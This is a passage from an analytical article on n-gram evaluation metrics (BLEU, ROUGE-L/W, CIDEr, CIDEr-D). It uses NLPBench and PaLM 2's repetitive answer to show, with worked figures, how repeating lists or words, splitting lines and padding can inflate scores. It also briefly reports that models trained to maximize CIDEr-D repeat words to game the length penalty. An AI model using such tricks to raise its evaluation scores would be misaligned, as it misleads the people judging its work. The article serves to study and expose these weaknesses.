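The first copy of the list adds A to the longest common subsequence, the second adds B, the third C and the fourth D. Each copy adds four tokens but only one match, which still raises F1 as long as F1 is below 0.5. A fifth copy adds no matches because all four items are already matched.

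If a list has *m* distinct items, then *m* copies of it in a row contain every ordering of those items as a subsequence. The first item of any ordering can be taken from the first copy, the second item from the second copy, and so on. A model that can produce the correct items but not their order can therefore always reach a recall of 1 by repeating the list enough times.

F1 limits the gain from repetition. For a reversed list of *m* items, one copy scores 1/*m* and *m* copies score 2/(*m* + 1), so repetition can almost double the score. With ten items, it rises from 0.10 to 0.18. Repeating a list that is nearly in order lowers its score. For the same reference, B A C D scores 0.75 when written once and 0.67 when written twice, although the second copy completes the LCS.

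A similar trick works on exam questions that ask for labels. In the rhetorical-relations question, a model could write all four labels after each of the four numbers. This 20-token answer doesn't identify which relation belongs to which paragraph, but it contains the whole reference in order. Its F1 is 16/28, or 0.57, compared with 0.42 for PaLM 2's actual answer. The four labels can follow each number in any order.

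PaLM 2 instead repeated one label, and only one copy of that label can match. Repetition can raise ROUGE-L only if the repeated passage contains words from the reference that the LCS still lacks. "Elaboration" was already in the LCS, so further copies could not raise the score.

The same paper by Lin and Och includes a partial remedy, a variant called ROUGE-W that gives more credit to matches that are next to each other in both texts. A run of *k* adjacent matches counts as *k*<sup>α</sup>, with α above 1, and the formula scales the total back so that a perfect answer still scores 1. In the repeated list, the matching items come from different copies and are never adjacent. With α = 2, which Lin and Och use in their worked example, one to four copies score 0.25, 0.24, 0.22 and 0.20, so repeating the list no longer raises the score.

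With α = 1.2, which Lin calls typical, repetition still raises the ROUGE-W score, but by less. One to four copies score 0.25, 0.30, 0.31 and 0.32, while ordinary ROUGE-L reaches 0.40. If Grusky is right about the mix-up, caption researchers took a number that reduces the gain from repetition in ROUGE-W and used it as β in ROUGE-L, where it increases that gain.

### One line or several

All of these scores use the sentence-level version of ROUGE-L, which treats the candidate as a single sequence of tokens. A summary-level version, for texts of several sentences, compares each reference sentence with every candidate sentence separately and counts the reference tokens that belong to at least one of the resulting subsequences. This count, the *union LCS*, replaces *L*. Google Research's *ROUGE score* package offers both versions. Its sentence-level version ignores line breaks, while its summary-level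 version treats them as sentence boundaries.

Scoring a summary as one sequence instead of using the union LCS can change its ROUGE-L score a great deal. In Grusky's test, treating each summary as one unbroken text lowered the simple summarizer's score by 11.17 points. With a single sequence, the matched words must appear in the same order throughout the summary and the reference, while the union LCS doesn't require the sentences to be in the same order.

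This also changes which answers get too much credit. If a model writes copies of D C B A on separate lines, the program compares each copy with the reference separately and matches the same single item every time. The union stays at one token, and one, two and three copies score 0.25, 0.17 and 0.125, so repeating the list now only lowers the score. But if the model writes D, C, B and A on four separate lines, each line matches a different item and the answer scores a perfect 1, even though the order is completely wrong.

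Numbered answers have the same problem. Suppose a model gives the four rhetorical relations in reverse, as "1 Antithesis", "2 Restatement", "3 Concession" and "4 Elaboration", so that every label goes with the wrong paragraph. On one line, this answer scores 0.50, which the numbers alone could produce. On four lines, it scores 0.75, because the program counts both tokens of "1 Antithesis" and "2 Restatement" and one token from each of the other lines. PaLM 2's answer and its reference are each on one line, so both versions give it 0.42.

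## CIDEr and CIDEr-D: weighted word matches and the repair against repetition

Repeating "Elaboration" did not raise PaLM 2's score under BLEU or ROUGE-L. Under the original CIDEr, repetition can raise the score, at least the part based on single words. CIDEr compares the proportions of words in two texts, so a correct word that fills most of an answer leaves the wrong words with little influence. Vedantam and colleagues noticed this weakness, and their paper introducing CIDEr also includes a revised version, CIDEr-D, to fix it. It therefore matters a great deal which version a program computes, and the name the program prints does not reliably show which one it is.

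### Giving rare words more weight

CIDEr starts by reducing words to their stems, so that "fishes", "fishing" and "fished" all become "fish". It then counts the n-grams of one to four words in each text and gives each n-gram a weight called TF-IDF, for "term frequency–inverse document frequency". For n-gram *k* in text *s*, the weight is

$$g_k(s) = \frac{h_k(s)}{\sum_l h_l(s)} \cdot \log\frac{N}{d_k}$$

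Here *h<sub>k</sub>(s)* is the number of times the n-gram occurs in the text, *N* is the number of items in the dataset (images for captions, questions for an exam), and *d<sub>k</sub>* is the number of items whose references contain the n-gram. The fraction grows as the n-gram occurs more often in the text. The logarithm shrinks as more items have references that contain the n-gram, and it is zero when all of them do.

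Take the question about the capital of France again, and suppose it belongs to a test of 100 questions with one reference each.

| Word | References containing it | log(100/*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| is, the | 50 each | 0.69 |
| capital, French | 5 each | 3.00 |
| Paris, Lyon | 1 each | 4.61 |

"Paris" now counts for more than six times as much as "is". To compare two texts, CIDEr treats each one as a vector, a list of numbers with one entry for every n-gram. It then computes the *cosine similarity* of the two vectors. The program multiplies the two weights of each shared n-gram, adds up the products, and divides by the lengths of both vectors (the length is the square root of the sum of the squared weights). The result is 1 if both texts use the same n-grams in the same proportions and 0 if they share none. For a candidate *c* and *m* references *s*<sub>1</sub> to *s<sub>m</sub>*,

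$$\text{CIDEr}_n = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{g^n(c)\cdot g^n(s_j)}{\lVert g^n(c)\rVert\,\lVert g^n(s_j)\rVert}, \qquad \text{CIDEr} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4}\text{CIDEr}_n$$

On single words, the answer "Paris" has a similarity of 0.73 with the reference "Paris is the French capital", while "Lyon is the capital" has a similarity of 0.28. F1 on single words ranks the Lyon answer higher. Including longer n-grams lowers both similarity scores but doesn't change their order. If "is the" occurs in 20 references and every other bigram in one, the full score is 0.18 for "Paris" and 0.08 for "Lyon is the capital".

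So the weights can do real good, and Vedantam and colleagues found that removing them made CIDEr agree with people significantly less often. They also make a score depend heavily on single rare words. Labbé, Pellegrini and Pinquier (2022), in *Is My Automatic Audio Captioning System So Bad?*, give an example from the captioning of sound recordings. The references describe a man (one says "a person") speaking and a goat bleating. "A man speaks and a sheep bleats" scores 0.344, while "a woman speaks and a goat bleats" scores 1.259. Each caption has one thing wrong. (These are SPIDEr scores, which average CIDEr-D with SPICE, but the authors think the rare-word weights are probably responsible for jumps like this.)

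### Scoring PaLM 2's answer

The real weights for NLPBench depend on all its references, so a worked example needs assumptions. Suppose that the program removes punctuation, that the numerals occur in every reference and so have weight 0, and that every concept word has weight 1. The reference then consists of four equal words: "Elaboration", "Concession", "Restatement" and "Antithesis". PaLM 2's answer consists of "Location", "Condition" and some number *k* of copies of "Elaboration". The total count in the TF-IDF formula cancels out of the cosine, so plain counts will do:

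$$\text{CIDEr}_1 = \frac{k \cdot 1}{\sqrt{k^2+2}\;\cdot\sqrt{4}}$$

The 2 under the root comes from the wrong words, "Location" and "Condition". They make up two thirds of the sum under the root when "Elaboration" appears once, but only 2/38 when it appears six times, so repetition nearly removes their effect on the score.

| Copies of "Elaboration" | Single words | All four n-gram lengths | Single words, if numerals weigh 1 |
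|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.114 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.149 | 0.57 |
| 6 | 0.49 | 0.145 | 0.50 |

The single-word score can't exceed 0.50 because "Elaboration" is only one of four equally weighted words in the reference. The maximum is higher when one word has most of the reference's weight, and it is 1 for a one-word reference. If the reference is "Paris", the hedged answer "Lyon, Paris" scores 0.71 on single words, and "Lyon, Paris, Paris, Paris" scores 0.95.

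The third column of the table also counts longer n-grams, again with equal weights, which is reasonable because most bigrams in exam answers probably occur in a single reference. The only longer match is "Elaboration 2". The bigram "Elaboration Elaboration" occurs three times in the full answer and never in the reference, so bigram similarity falls from 0.17 with one copy of "Elaboration" to 0.14 with three and 0.09 with six. The total still rises from one copy to three, but the last three copies, which come after the "3" in PaLM 2's answer, lower it very slightly.

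The result also depends on what the numerals weigh, and it is worth trying other values. If each numeral has weight *w*, the single-word score is

$$\text{CIDEr}_1 = \frac{k+3w^2}{\sqrt{(k^2+2+3w^2)(4+4w^2)}}$$

which peaks at 1 + 2/(3*w*²) copies. When *w* is close to 0, more copies always help. At *w* = 0.5 the peak is between three and four copies, and at *w* = 1 it is below two. The last three copies raise even the single-word score only if *w* is below about 0.47. In a test with 62 questions, each numeral would have to occur in at least ten references for that, assuming that "Elaboration" occurs in one.

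So Song and colleagues' explanation has some basis in the original CIDEr, more than in BLEU or ROUGE-L. But repetition raises the score only when the weights are favorable, and most of the gain comes from the first couple of extra copies.

Unlike repeating one word, repeating a whole answer keeps the proportions of single words the same. The single-word score therefore doesn't change, but the n-grams that span two copies lower the scores for longer n-grams. With equal weights, "the bridge collapsed because" scores 0.47 against the 12-word reference about the bridge, and two copies score 0.43.

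### Averaging over references

With several references, CIDEr averages the similarities, while ROUGE-L takes the highest recall and the highest precision. Averaging suits captions, where a good description resembles what most people would write, but it is less suitable for questions with several acceptable answers. Suppose the references are "four" and "4". The answer "4" matches one exactly and shares no words with the other, so its single-word score is 0.50. The answer "four 4" has a similarity of 0.71 with each, so its average is 0.71. As with BLEU, repeating a meaning in different words raises the score, and clipping would not prevent this.

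Vedantam and colleagues tested CIDEr by showing people a human caption and asking which of two others was more similar to it. With 48 references per image, CIDEr scored the majority's choice higher in 84% of pairs. When both captions were correct descriptions written by people, agreement fell to 71.8%, compared with 64.8% for BLEU-4. In a pilot study, agreement for ROUGE-1, which counts single words, rose from 63% with one reference to 77% with five. NLPBench has only one reference. The participants were also asked only about similarity, not whether a caption was true, so the results give little reason to trust CIDEr for grading exam answers.

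### How CIDEr-D discourages repetition

Researchers use *gaming* to mean scoring highly on a metric with text that people would judge poor. Vedantam and colleagues expected this to happen once developers began optimizing systems for CIDEr. They wrote that basic CIDEr sometimes gives higher scores when a system repeats high-confidence words over long sentences. CIDEr-D makes three changes to prevent this.

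It drops stemming, so that a system has to use the correct form of each word. It adds a penalty for any difference in length between candidate and reference. But a system could satisfy the length penalty by repeating safe words until the sentence is long enough, so CIDEr-D also has clipping, which BLEU had used since 2002. The formula for n-grams of length *n* is

$$\text{CIDEr-D}_n = \frac{10}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} e^{-\frac{(l(c)-l(s_j))^2}{2\sigma^2}} \cdot \frac{\min\big(g^n(c),\,g^n(s_j)\big)\cdot g^n(s_j)}{\lVert g^n(c)\rVert\,\lVert g^n(s_j)\rVert}$$

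where *l* is the length in words and σ = 6. The full score is again the average over the four values of *n*. The minimum applies to each n-gram separately, and it appears only in the numerator. The vector length in the denominator still includes every copy, so a surplus copy earns nothing and makes the divisor larger.

With the same weights as before and clipping on plain counts, the single-word part of CIDEr-D for PaLM 2's answer is 0.29 with one copy of "Elaboration", 0.15 with three and 0.08 with six. In the original CIDEr, it rose from 0.29 to 0.49. The full CIDEr-D scores, which include all four n-gram lengths, the length penalty and the factor of 10, are 1.08, 0.73 and 0.39. Going from three copies to six lowers the CIDEr-D score by nearly half, while it made almost no difference to the original CIDEr score.

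The bridge example shows why CIDEr-D needed clipping in addition to the length penalty. The table omits the factor of 10 and weights all n-grams equally.

| Copies of "the bridge collapsed because" | Original CIDEr | With length penalty only | With length penalty and clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.08 |

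The length penalty alone would have made the repetition problem worse, because three copies, which match the reference's length exactly, would score more than twice as much as one. With clipping, every extra copy lowers the score.

Padding the fragment with other words can still raise its score: four different, unrelated words raise the score in the last column from 0.19 to 0.23. Unrelated words and repeated ones have the same effect on a BLEU score, but CIDEr-D squares the weights when it computes a vector's length. Two copies of a word therefore add four units to the sum of squares, while two different words add only two. As a result, CIDEr-D penalizes repetition more than other filler, roughly as its designers intended.

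"CIDEr: Consensus-based Image Description Evaluation" reports a rank correlation of 0.94 between CIDEr-D and the original CIDEr, and describes CIDEr-D as more robust to gaming. The high correlation means that the changes hardly affect how the metric ranks ordinary captions. The paper's example ranks 48 human-written captions for one photograph of a man fishing. A test of robustness would instead need captions written to exploit the metric, and the two versions should disagree on those.

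The length penalty also fits captions better than answers. It depends on the difference in word count, regardless of the reference's length. A candidate keeps 61% of its score if it is six words too long or too short, 25% at ten words, and 0.4% at twenty. *CIDEr-R* (dos Santos, Colombini and Avila, 2021) reports that captions in Microsoft's COCO dataset average 10.5 words with a standard deviation of 2.2, so differences of ten words are rare there. Exam answers vary far more in length. If the reference is one word, adding five wrong words to the right one reduces the score by only 29% through the length penalty, while a correct answer with a short explanation can lose nearly all of its score. On datasets whose references are long and vary in length, dos Santos and colleagues found that models trained to maximize CIDEr-D repeat words to reach the right length, despite the clipping.

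### Two metrics under one name

Chen and colleagues adopted CIDEr-D for the COCO evaluation server, and the software package pycocoevalcap descends from the same code. Ecosyste.ms' *pycocoevalcap* lists about 656,000 downloads in one month and 685 code repositories that depend on the package. The source code, reproduced in uithub's *Microsoft COCO Caption Evaluation*, contains the clipping, the length penalty with σ = 6 and the factor of 10. It has no stemming step, so it computes CIDEr-D, but it prints the result as "CIDEr". RL4LMs, a library for training language models with rewards, also computes CIDEr-D and calls it "CIDEr".

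Other software is clearer about which version it computes. Vedantam's code page offers CIDEr and CIDEr-D separately, and the audio-captioning package aac-metrics calls its function CIDEr-D (*Source code for aac_metrics.functional.cider_d*). But a score reported as "CIDEr" in a paper could be either one. Labbé and colleagues complain that some audio-captioning papers don't specify the version.

The original CIDEr runs from 0 to 1 and CIDEr-D from 0 to 10, and many papers also multiply the score by 100. A CIDEr-D score near 1 is therefore far below the maximum, but it is about what human captions score. When Chen and colleagues scored human captions against other human captions, CIDEr-D averaged 0.854 with five references and 0.910 with forty.

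The software also counts n-grams differently from the published formula. The TF-IDF formula divides each count by the total number of n-grams in the text, and the CIDEr-D formula applies the minimum to those relative frequencies, although the accompanying text describes clipping the number of occurrences. The division cancels out in the original CIDEr, but it affects the score in CIDEr-D. Suppose a model writes out the whole reference twice. Each word occurs twice as often, but its share of the answer is unchanged, so the printed formula clips nothing and the single-word similarity stays at 1. The code in pycocoevalcap, RL4LMs and aac-metrics multiplies the plain count by the rarity weight, so it clips every second copy and gives a similarity of 0.50, which makes it better than the formula at catching repetition.

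### Small test sets and short answers

Because the rarity weights come from the references in the test, a candidate's score also depends on the other questions. If the test has only one question, every n-gram in its reference occurs in every item, so each weight is log(1/1) = 0 and even a perfect answer scores 0. In *Cider Metrics for image captioning*, a question on the PyTorch forum, a pycocoevalcap user reported that one identical pair of texts scored 0 but two or more pairs did not. Vedantam's page warns about this problem and recommends using weights from COCO captions when there are only a few items. The aac-metrics code does not score fewer than two candidates.

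Weights computed from captions would not suit an exam well, because most technical terms never occur in captions and would all get the same maximum weight. Weights computed from a very small test have a similar problem. With two questions, a word in both references has weight 0 and a word in only one has weight log 2. If only one reference contains "the", then "the" counts as much as "Elaboration".

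An n-gram that occurs in no reference would make the formula divide by zero, so the software treats it as if it occurred in one, which gives it the highest possible weight. This rightly lowers the score of a wrong answer full of unusual words, but it also lowers the score of a correct explanation in words that no reference uses.

This software also gives short answers lower scores, even when they match the reference exactly. A one-word reference contains no bigrams or longer n-grams, so three of the four similarities are zero, and the answer "Paris" scores 2.5 out of 10 even if the reference is also "Paris". A perfect two-word answer scores 5, and only a perfect answer of at least four words can reach 10.

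### What PaLM 2's CIDEr scores suggest

Song and colleagues report "CIDEr" scores without saying which version they used. Their results for short-answer questions suggest CIDEr-D, but the column labels in their table appear to be wrong. The columns are labeled as BLEU with and without shared context, then ROUGE-L with and without, then CIDEr with and without. Some models have no results on questions with context, for instance because the prompts grew too long, and their rows are blank in the first three columns and filled in the last three. That makes sense only if the first three columns are BLEU, ROUGE-L and CIDEr *with* context, and the last three are the same metrics *without* it.

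On that reading, these are the scores without shared context, all with a system prompt:

| Metric | Worked examples | PaLM 2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | No | 25.66 | 8.69 | 14.31 |
| BLEU | Yes | 24.60 | 17.01 | 20.17 |
| ROUGE-L | No | 12.70 | 7.75 | 9.46 |
| ROUGE-L | Yes | 15.62 | 13.26 | 14.32 |
| CIDEr | No | 18.85 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| CIDEr | Yes | 32.05 | 27.19 | 15.90 |

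The numbers in the BLEU rows were originally labelled ROUGE-L. PaLM 2 still leads on all three metrics, but its lead on ROUGE-L is much smaller than the original labels imply, and with worked examples it is little more than a point over GPT-4. The ROUGE-L score of 0.48 that looked too low for GPT-3.5 on questions with context would be a CIDEr score.

The CIDEr scores without context are in the last column under either reading. GPT-3.5's score of 0.00 is hard to explain with the original metric, because its answers shared enough words with the references to score 8.69 on BLEU, and nearly any shared word would raise the cosine above zero. The score is easy to explain with CIDEr-D, under which an answer 30 words longer than its reference keeps about four millionths of the score it would otherwise have, however correct it is. Adding worked examples, which probably made the answers shorter, raised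 GPT-3.5's score from 0.00 to 27.19 even though its accuracy fell.

If Song and colleagues did use CIDEr-D, the repeats in PaLM 2's answer lowered that answer's score, and the model's lead without worked examples probably comes from short answers. A few answers may account for that lead. Several CIDEr scores in the table are above 10, so Song and colleagues must have rescaled them, presumably by 100 as with BLEU and ROUGE-L. NLPBench has 62 short-answer questions without context, so one answer that exactly reproduces a reference of four or more words would then add at least 16 points to a model's average. PaLM 2 led GPT-4 by 19 points. With worked examples and an instruction to reason step by step, GPT-4 scored 35.73 and PaLM 2 scored 9.57.

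## Why wrong reasoning can match and correct reasoning can fail to

Song and colleagues pointed to repetition, but they also found that PaLM 2 could describe individual concepts accurately while often muddling the logical connections between them. This second explanation fits the metrics' formulas much better. BLEU, ROUGE-L and CIDEr compare strings of tokens, and none of them represents how one thing relates to another. An answer that reverses the reference's reasoning can therefore score nearly as high as one that preserves it, and a correct answer in different words can score close to zero.

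### Wrong answers in the right words

Suppose the question is what caused a famine and how long it lasted, and the 12-word reference is "The drought was the cause of the famine, which lasted three years". The table shows the scores for three wrong answers and a correct one, with punctuation removed. The CIDEr scores are from the original version of the metric, with all n-grams weighted equally.

| Answer | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L (F1) | CIDEr |
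|---|---|---|---|
| "The famine was the cause of the drought, which lasted three years" | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| "The drought was not the cause of the famine, which lasted three years" | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| "The drought was the cause of the famine, which lasted ten years" | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| "Crops failed for lack of rain, and people starved for three years" | 0 | 0.25 | 0.07 |

The first answer swaps cause and effect but uses exactly the same words as the reference, so its BLEU-1 is 1. Its single-word CIDEr similarity is also 1, whatever the rarity weights. The swap lowers only scores that depend on word order. ROUGE-L falls because "drought" and "famine" drop out of the longest common subsequence, and BLEU-4 falls because the longer n-grams that contain either word in its new context don't match the reference.

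In the second answer, "not" adds one unmatched word and breaks a few n-grams. "The drought was clearly the cause" would lose exactly as much on all three metrics, although it agrees with the reference. Similarly, writing "3" for "three" lowers the scores as much as writing "ten". The formulas penalize a mismatch without measuring whether it matters. CIDEr's real weights could make this worse for negation, because "not" probably occurs in many references and would therefore carry little weight.

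The same "not" lowers the score even less in a longer answer. An exact copy of a 50-word reference with "not" added still has a ROUGE-L F1 of 0.99. *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (2020) describes such errors as "drowned out" by the rest of the overlap.

This also happens with sentences that were not written to illustrate it. Zeidler, Opitz and Frank (2022), in *A Dynamic, Interpreted CheckList for Meaning-oriented NLG Metric Evaluation*, collected sentence pairs that differ in one respect and compared BLEU with people's ratings of how related the sentences are, with both scaled from 0 to 1.

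| Difference between the sentences | Pairs | BLEU | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| One negates the other | 156 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| One word replaced by its opposite | 157 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Active and passive | 78 | 0.11 | 0.98 |
| Roles swapped | 8 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

BLEU scored sentences with opposite meanings about six times as high as sentences with the same meaning. The human raters were judging relatedness, and "the man is exercising" is clearly related to "the man is not exercising", so their ratings of 0.6 don't mean they overlooked the contradictions. BLEU was stricter than people about swapped roles, as in "The turtle is following the fish" and "The fish is following the turtle", probably because a swap disrupts most of the n-grams in such a short sentence. With only eight pairs, the figure is rough.

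Newer metrics share some of these problems. In *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics*, Sai, Dixit and colleagues (2021) edited sentences automatically and asked 15 annotators how much each kind of edit changed the meaning. For translations, even the scores from three metrics built on language models did not reflect the damage done by adding negations, substituting opposites, or changing names and numbers.

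### Rearranging the matched phrases

BLEU checks token order only within runs of up to four tokens, not where those runs occur in the sentence. In *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (2006), Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn worked out how much freedom this leaves in word order. They split a machine translation about a prisoner's flight to Miami wherever two neighboring tokens did not form a bigram found in any reference. This produced eight blocks, including "Appeared calm", "he was" and "to the American plane".

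Every matching n-gram lies inside one of these blocks, because an n-gram that crosses a mark contains a bigram that appears in no reference. Reordering the blocks therefore keeps every match. A jumbled version that begins "which will he was, when taken" gets the same BLEU score as the original.

Counting the blocks is easy. A translation of *k* tokens would fall into *k* separate pieces if no bigram matched, and each matching bigram joins two of them. With *b* matching bigrams there are *k* − *b* blocks, which can stand in

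$$(k-b)!$$

different orders. The Miami translation has 18 tokens and 10 matching bigrams, so there are 8! = 40,320 orders. For some translations by one of the best systems of 2005, the number exceeded 10<sup>73</sup>. A perfect copy of a reference is a single block and has only one order, so the problem shrinks as the overlap grows.

The answer with cause and effect swapped has 12 words. Its nine matching bigrams form three blocks, which can be arranged in six orders. One order, "which lasted three years was the cause of the drought the famine", still has a BLEU-4 of 0.61 and, with equal weights, a CIDEr of 0.66. Two of the other orders score higher than the original because they put "famine" before "which", which creates new matches. ROUGE-L does better here because it only counts matches that follow one order throughout, so its F1 drops from 0.83 to 0.50.

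Callison-Burch and his co-authors also point out that unmatched words are interchangeable. Replacing "when" and "taken" in the Miami translation with "black" and "helicopters" would not change its score.

Nobody expects a language model to shuffle its phrases like this. The argument shows only that a huge number of sentences, most of them worse than the original output, can get the same BLEU score. There is also an example from a real evaluation. The reference says that Iran had announced that Kharazi would boycott a conference. One system wrote that Iran had "already stated that Kharazi's statements to the conference", with no mention of a boycott, and another wrote that he "will not attend the conference". The first has more matching single words (27 against 24) and bigrams (20 against 19), while the second has more four-token matches (12 against 10). Two judges rated how much of the meaning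 each translation kept, from 1 to 5. They gave the first a 3 and a 2 and the second a 5 and a 4.

### One sentence for every video

An answer may score well without responding to the question. Caglayan, Madhyastha and Specia (2020), in *Curious Case of Language Generation Evaluation Metrics*, searched a captioning dataset's training captions for the single sentence that would get the highest BLEU score if given for every test item. For a set of short videos, the sentence was "A man is playing".

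| Output for every item | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L | CIDEr-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videos: "A man is playing" | 30.6 | 59.7 | 0.15 |
| Videos: strong captioning model | 47.9 | 71.5 | 0.78 |
| Photographs: "A pizza is sitting on top of a table" | 9.1 | 34.8 | 0.07 |
| Photographs: strong captioning model | 34.4 | 55.5 | 1.06 |

A sentence that ignores the video gets nearly two thirds of the strong model's BLEU score and more than four fifths of its ROUGE-L score. The effect is much smaller for photographs. One likely reason is that each photograph has only five reference captions, while each video has up to 41. With 41 captions, there is a good chance that at least one contains "a man is playing" and at least one is short enough for a four-word candidate to avoid most of the brevity penalty.

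CIDEr-D does far better because it weights phrases by rarity, so phrases that fit many videos earn little credit. But the search was for the sentence with the best BLEU score, and a search for the best CIDEr-D score might have found one that scores higher on CIDEr-D.

The same paper tests how much different words affect BLEU. It scores one set of human photo captions against the other four sets, then replaces selected words with a marker for an unknown word. Replacing every "a" with the marker cuts BLEU from 19.95 to 9.20. Replacing the same number of randomly chosen content words cuts it only to 13.63, although the captions lose far more information. Changing every "woman" to "man" lowers BLEU from 19.96 to 19.63 and CIDEr-D from 0.896 to 0.889. These drops are small partly because "woman" makes up only 0.54% of the words and appears in perhaps one caption in twenty. Even so, a developer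 who saw BLEU fall by 0.33 points would be unlikely to suspect that a model had stopped describing women.

### Correct answers in other words

The famine table's last row shows the opposite error. "Crops failed for lack of rain, and people starved for three years" is right, but it shares only "of", "three" and "years" with the reference. A correct answer to the rhetorical-relations question can fail in the same way. Suppose a model had written:

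> The first paragraph is an example of elaboration, the second concession, the third restatement, and the fourth antithesis.

Without punctuation, this has 18 tokens and the reference has 8. The longest common subsequence is the four labels, so the ROUGE-L F1 is 8/26, or 0.31. PaLM 2's wrong answer gets 0.42.

Both answers match four tokens. The correct one matches "elaboration", "concession", "restatement" and "antithesis", while PaLM 2's matches "Elaboration" and the numbers 1, 2 and 3. ROUGE-L counts a list number as much as a label, so PaLM 2's answer scores higher only because it is seven tokens shorter. A correct answer without numerals would have to be under 11 words to beat it.

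If the program ignored numerals as well as punctuation, the correct answer would win, 0.36 to 0.17. If it counted punctuation, the correct answer would lose by more, 0.22 to 0.50. Which answer scores higher therefore depends on how the program treats numerals and punctuation, which few papers report.

The other metrics don't score the correct answer higher either. It has no matching bigram, so its unsmoothed BLEU-4 is zero with or without punctuation, while PaLM 2's answer gets 0.19 when punctuation is counted. On CIDEr-D, with the weights assumed earlier and zero weight for words like "the", both answers score 0.39 out of 10. The correct answer has much more relevant vocabulary, but it is ten words longer than the reference, and the length penalty cuts its score by three quarters.

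Human captions can also score lower than a model's. Caglayan et al. scored human-written captions for photographs against one another, then scored a captioning model against the same references. The human captions scored 19.5 on BLEU and 0.88 on CIDEr-D, while the model's scored 30.3 and 1.05. People describe a picture in many ways, while a trained model tends to choose the most common wording, which is more likely to match the references.

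Free-form answers from language models can have hardly any overlap with the reference text. *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions* (2026) compared four open models' answers to 11,515 Reddit questions against reference summaries, and all four models scored below 1 out of 100 on BLEU-4. Scores this low probably reflect length and style more than anything else.

### Does averaging over many answers help?

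A fair objection is that single sentences prove little against overlap metrics, because BLEU's inventors claimed only that it would work on average over a whole test set. Callison-Burch and his co-authors mostly accept this. They think BLEU is suitable for tracking incremental changes to one system, tuning a system's settings, and comparing systems that work in similar ways.

The evidence comes from seven Arabic-to-English entries in a 2005 evaluation. The entry that people ranked first came sixth on BLEU. It was unusual because English speakers had chosen among automatic translations of each phrase and edited the result. BLEU accounted for only 14% of the variation in human ratings of meaning across all seven entries, but 87% when this entry was excluded. Six systems are not many, and most of them had been tuned to raise BLEU, but the difference is large.

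This defense doesn't apply to the comparison in NLPBench. PaLM 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 come from two companies and, judging by their scores, probably wrote answers of quite different lengths, so they are more like the seven entries than the six.

NLPBench also allows a rough test of the narrower claim about changes to one system. Song and colleagues gave each model the same questions under all eight combinations of including or omitting worked examples, a system prompt, and an instruction to reason step by step. If overlap scores track changes well, they should rise and fall with accuracy across the eight combinations. The table shows the correlations for short-answer questions without shared context, with the score columns relabeled as before.

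| Model | Range of accuracy | Correlation of accuracy with BLEU | Correlation of accuracy with ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 | 31–40% | −0.55 | −0.26 |
| GPT-3.5 | 33–65% | −0.26 | −0.19 |
| GPT-4 | 57–79% | 0.71 | 0.36 |

For GPT-4, the scores track accuracy, but for the other two models they tend to fall as accuracy rises. Eight data points per model and 62 questions are too few to establish a negative relationship, and the overlap scores leave out questions without a unique answer. Still, choosing a prompt for PaLM 2 by its BLEU score would have selected the one with the second-lowest accuracy. A new prompt often changes the form of the answers, and the metrics are highly sensitive to form, so changing the prompt isn't the kind of small change the defense applies to.

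### Do several references help?

The other common defense is that one reference is too few. Scialom and Hill (2021) tested this in *BEAMetrics* by measuring how well metrics agree with human judgments of correctness on several tasks. Extra references helped on one set of image captions, where BLEU's correlation with the judgments rose from 0.30 with one reference to 0.50 with all of them, and ROUGE-L's rose from 0.41 to 0.52.

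In question answering, by contrast, BLEU's correlation with correctness was 0.11 and ROUGE-L's was 0.35 on 9,000 answers to open questions. Answer length alone, without any reference, had a correlation of 0.15. On 300 answers to questions about pictures, using all the references instead of one lowered BLEU's correlation from 0.19 to 0.16 and left ROUGE-L's at 0.20.

*BLEUBERI* (2025) makes a stronger case for BLEU. With references written by language models, BLEU's choices between answers to general instructions agreed with people's preferences nearly as well as those of leading reward models, which are trained to predict such preferences. More references improved the agreement, especially when better models wrote them. But people can prefer an answer without finding it correct. They may like its completeness, tone or layout, and a strong model's answer is a good example of all three.

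The rhetorical-relations question shows why extra references are less useful for judging correctness. If we add the correct prose answer as a second reference, a model that writes that sentence scores 1 on ROUGE-L instead of 0.31. But a model that writes the same sentence with the four labels in reverse order, so that every label is wrong, also improves, from 0.08 to 0.78, because the other 14 words still match.

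## Measured effects of repetition on question-answering scores

Song and colleagues attributed PaLM 2's high scores to repetition but did not measure its effect. In a 2021 study, deliberately repeating the opening of a paragraph-length answer raised its ROUGE-L score by less than a point. In a 2025 study, deliberately repeating short answers made software for detecting false answers look more accurate, even though the repetition probably lowered the answers' own scores.

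### PaLM 2's lead in NLPBench

With no worked examples in the prompt, PaLM 2 answered 44.8% of the short-answer questions correctly, GPT-3.5 answered 70.0% and GPT-4 answered 75.4%. PaLM 2 nevertheless had the highest overlap scores of the five models on all six measures. The table gives them for the three strongest models, with the column labels corrected as before. (PaLM 2 leads under the original labels too.)

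| Score | PaLM 2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU, questions with shared context | 3.35 | 0.10 | 0.63 |
| ROUGE-L, with context | 10.89 | 5.83 | 6.47 |
| CIDEr, with context | 23.19 | 0.48 | 9.32 |
| BLEU, without context | 23.21 | 8.75 | 11.83 |
| ROUGE-L, without context | 14.06 | 10.91 | 9.85 |
| CIDEr, without context | 19.02 | 14.23 | 6.28 |

Overlap scores can therefore rank models in the wrong order by a wide margin, but the reason is harder to establish. Song and colleagues looked for it in PaLM 2's errors. However, the scores cover both right and wrong answers, and nearly half of PaLM 2's answers were right. If those right answers were short and close to the references, they could account for PaLM 2's entire lead, even if its repetitive wrong answers lowered its scores. The only repetitive answer shown in the paper fits this explanation better than the original one, because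 the repetition lowers its BLEU and ROUGE-L scores.

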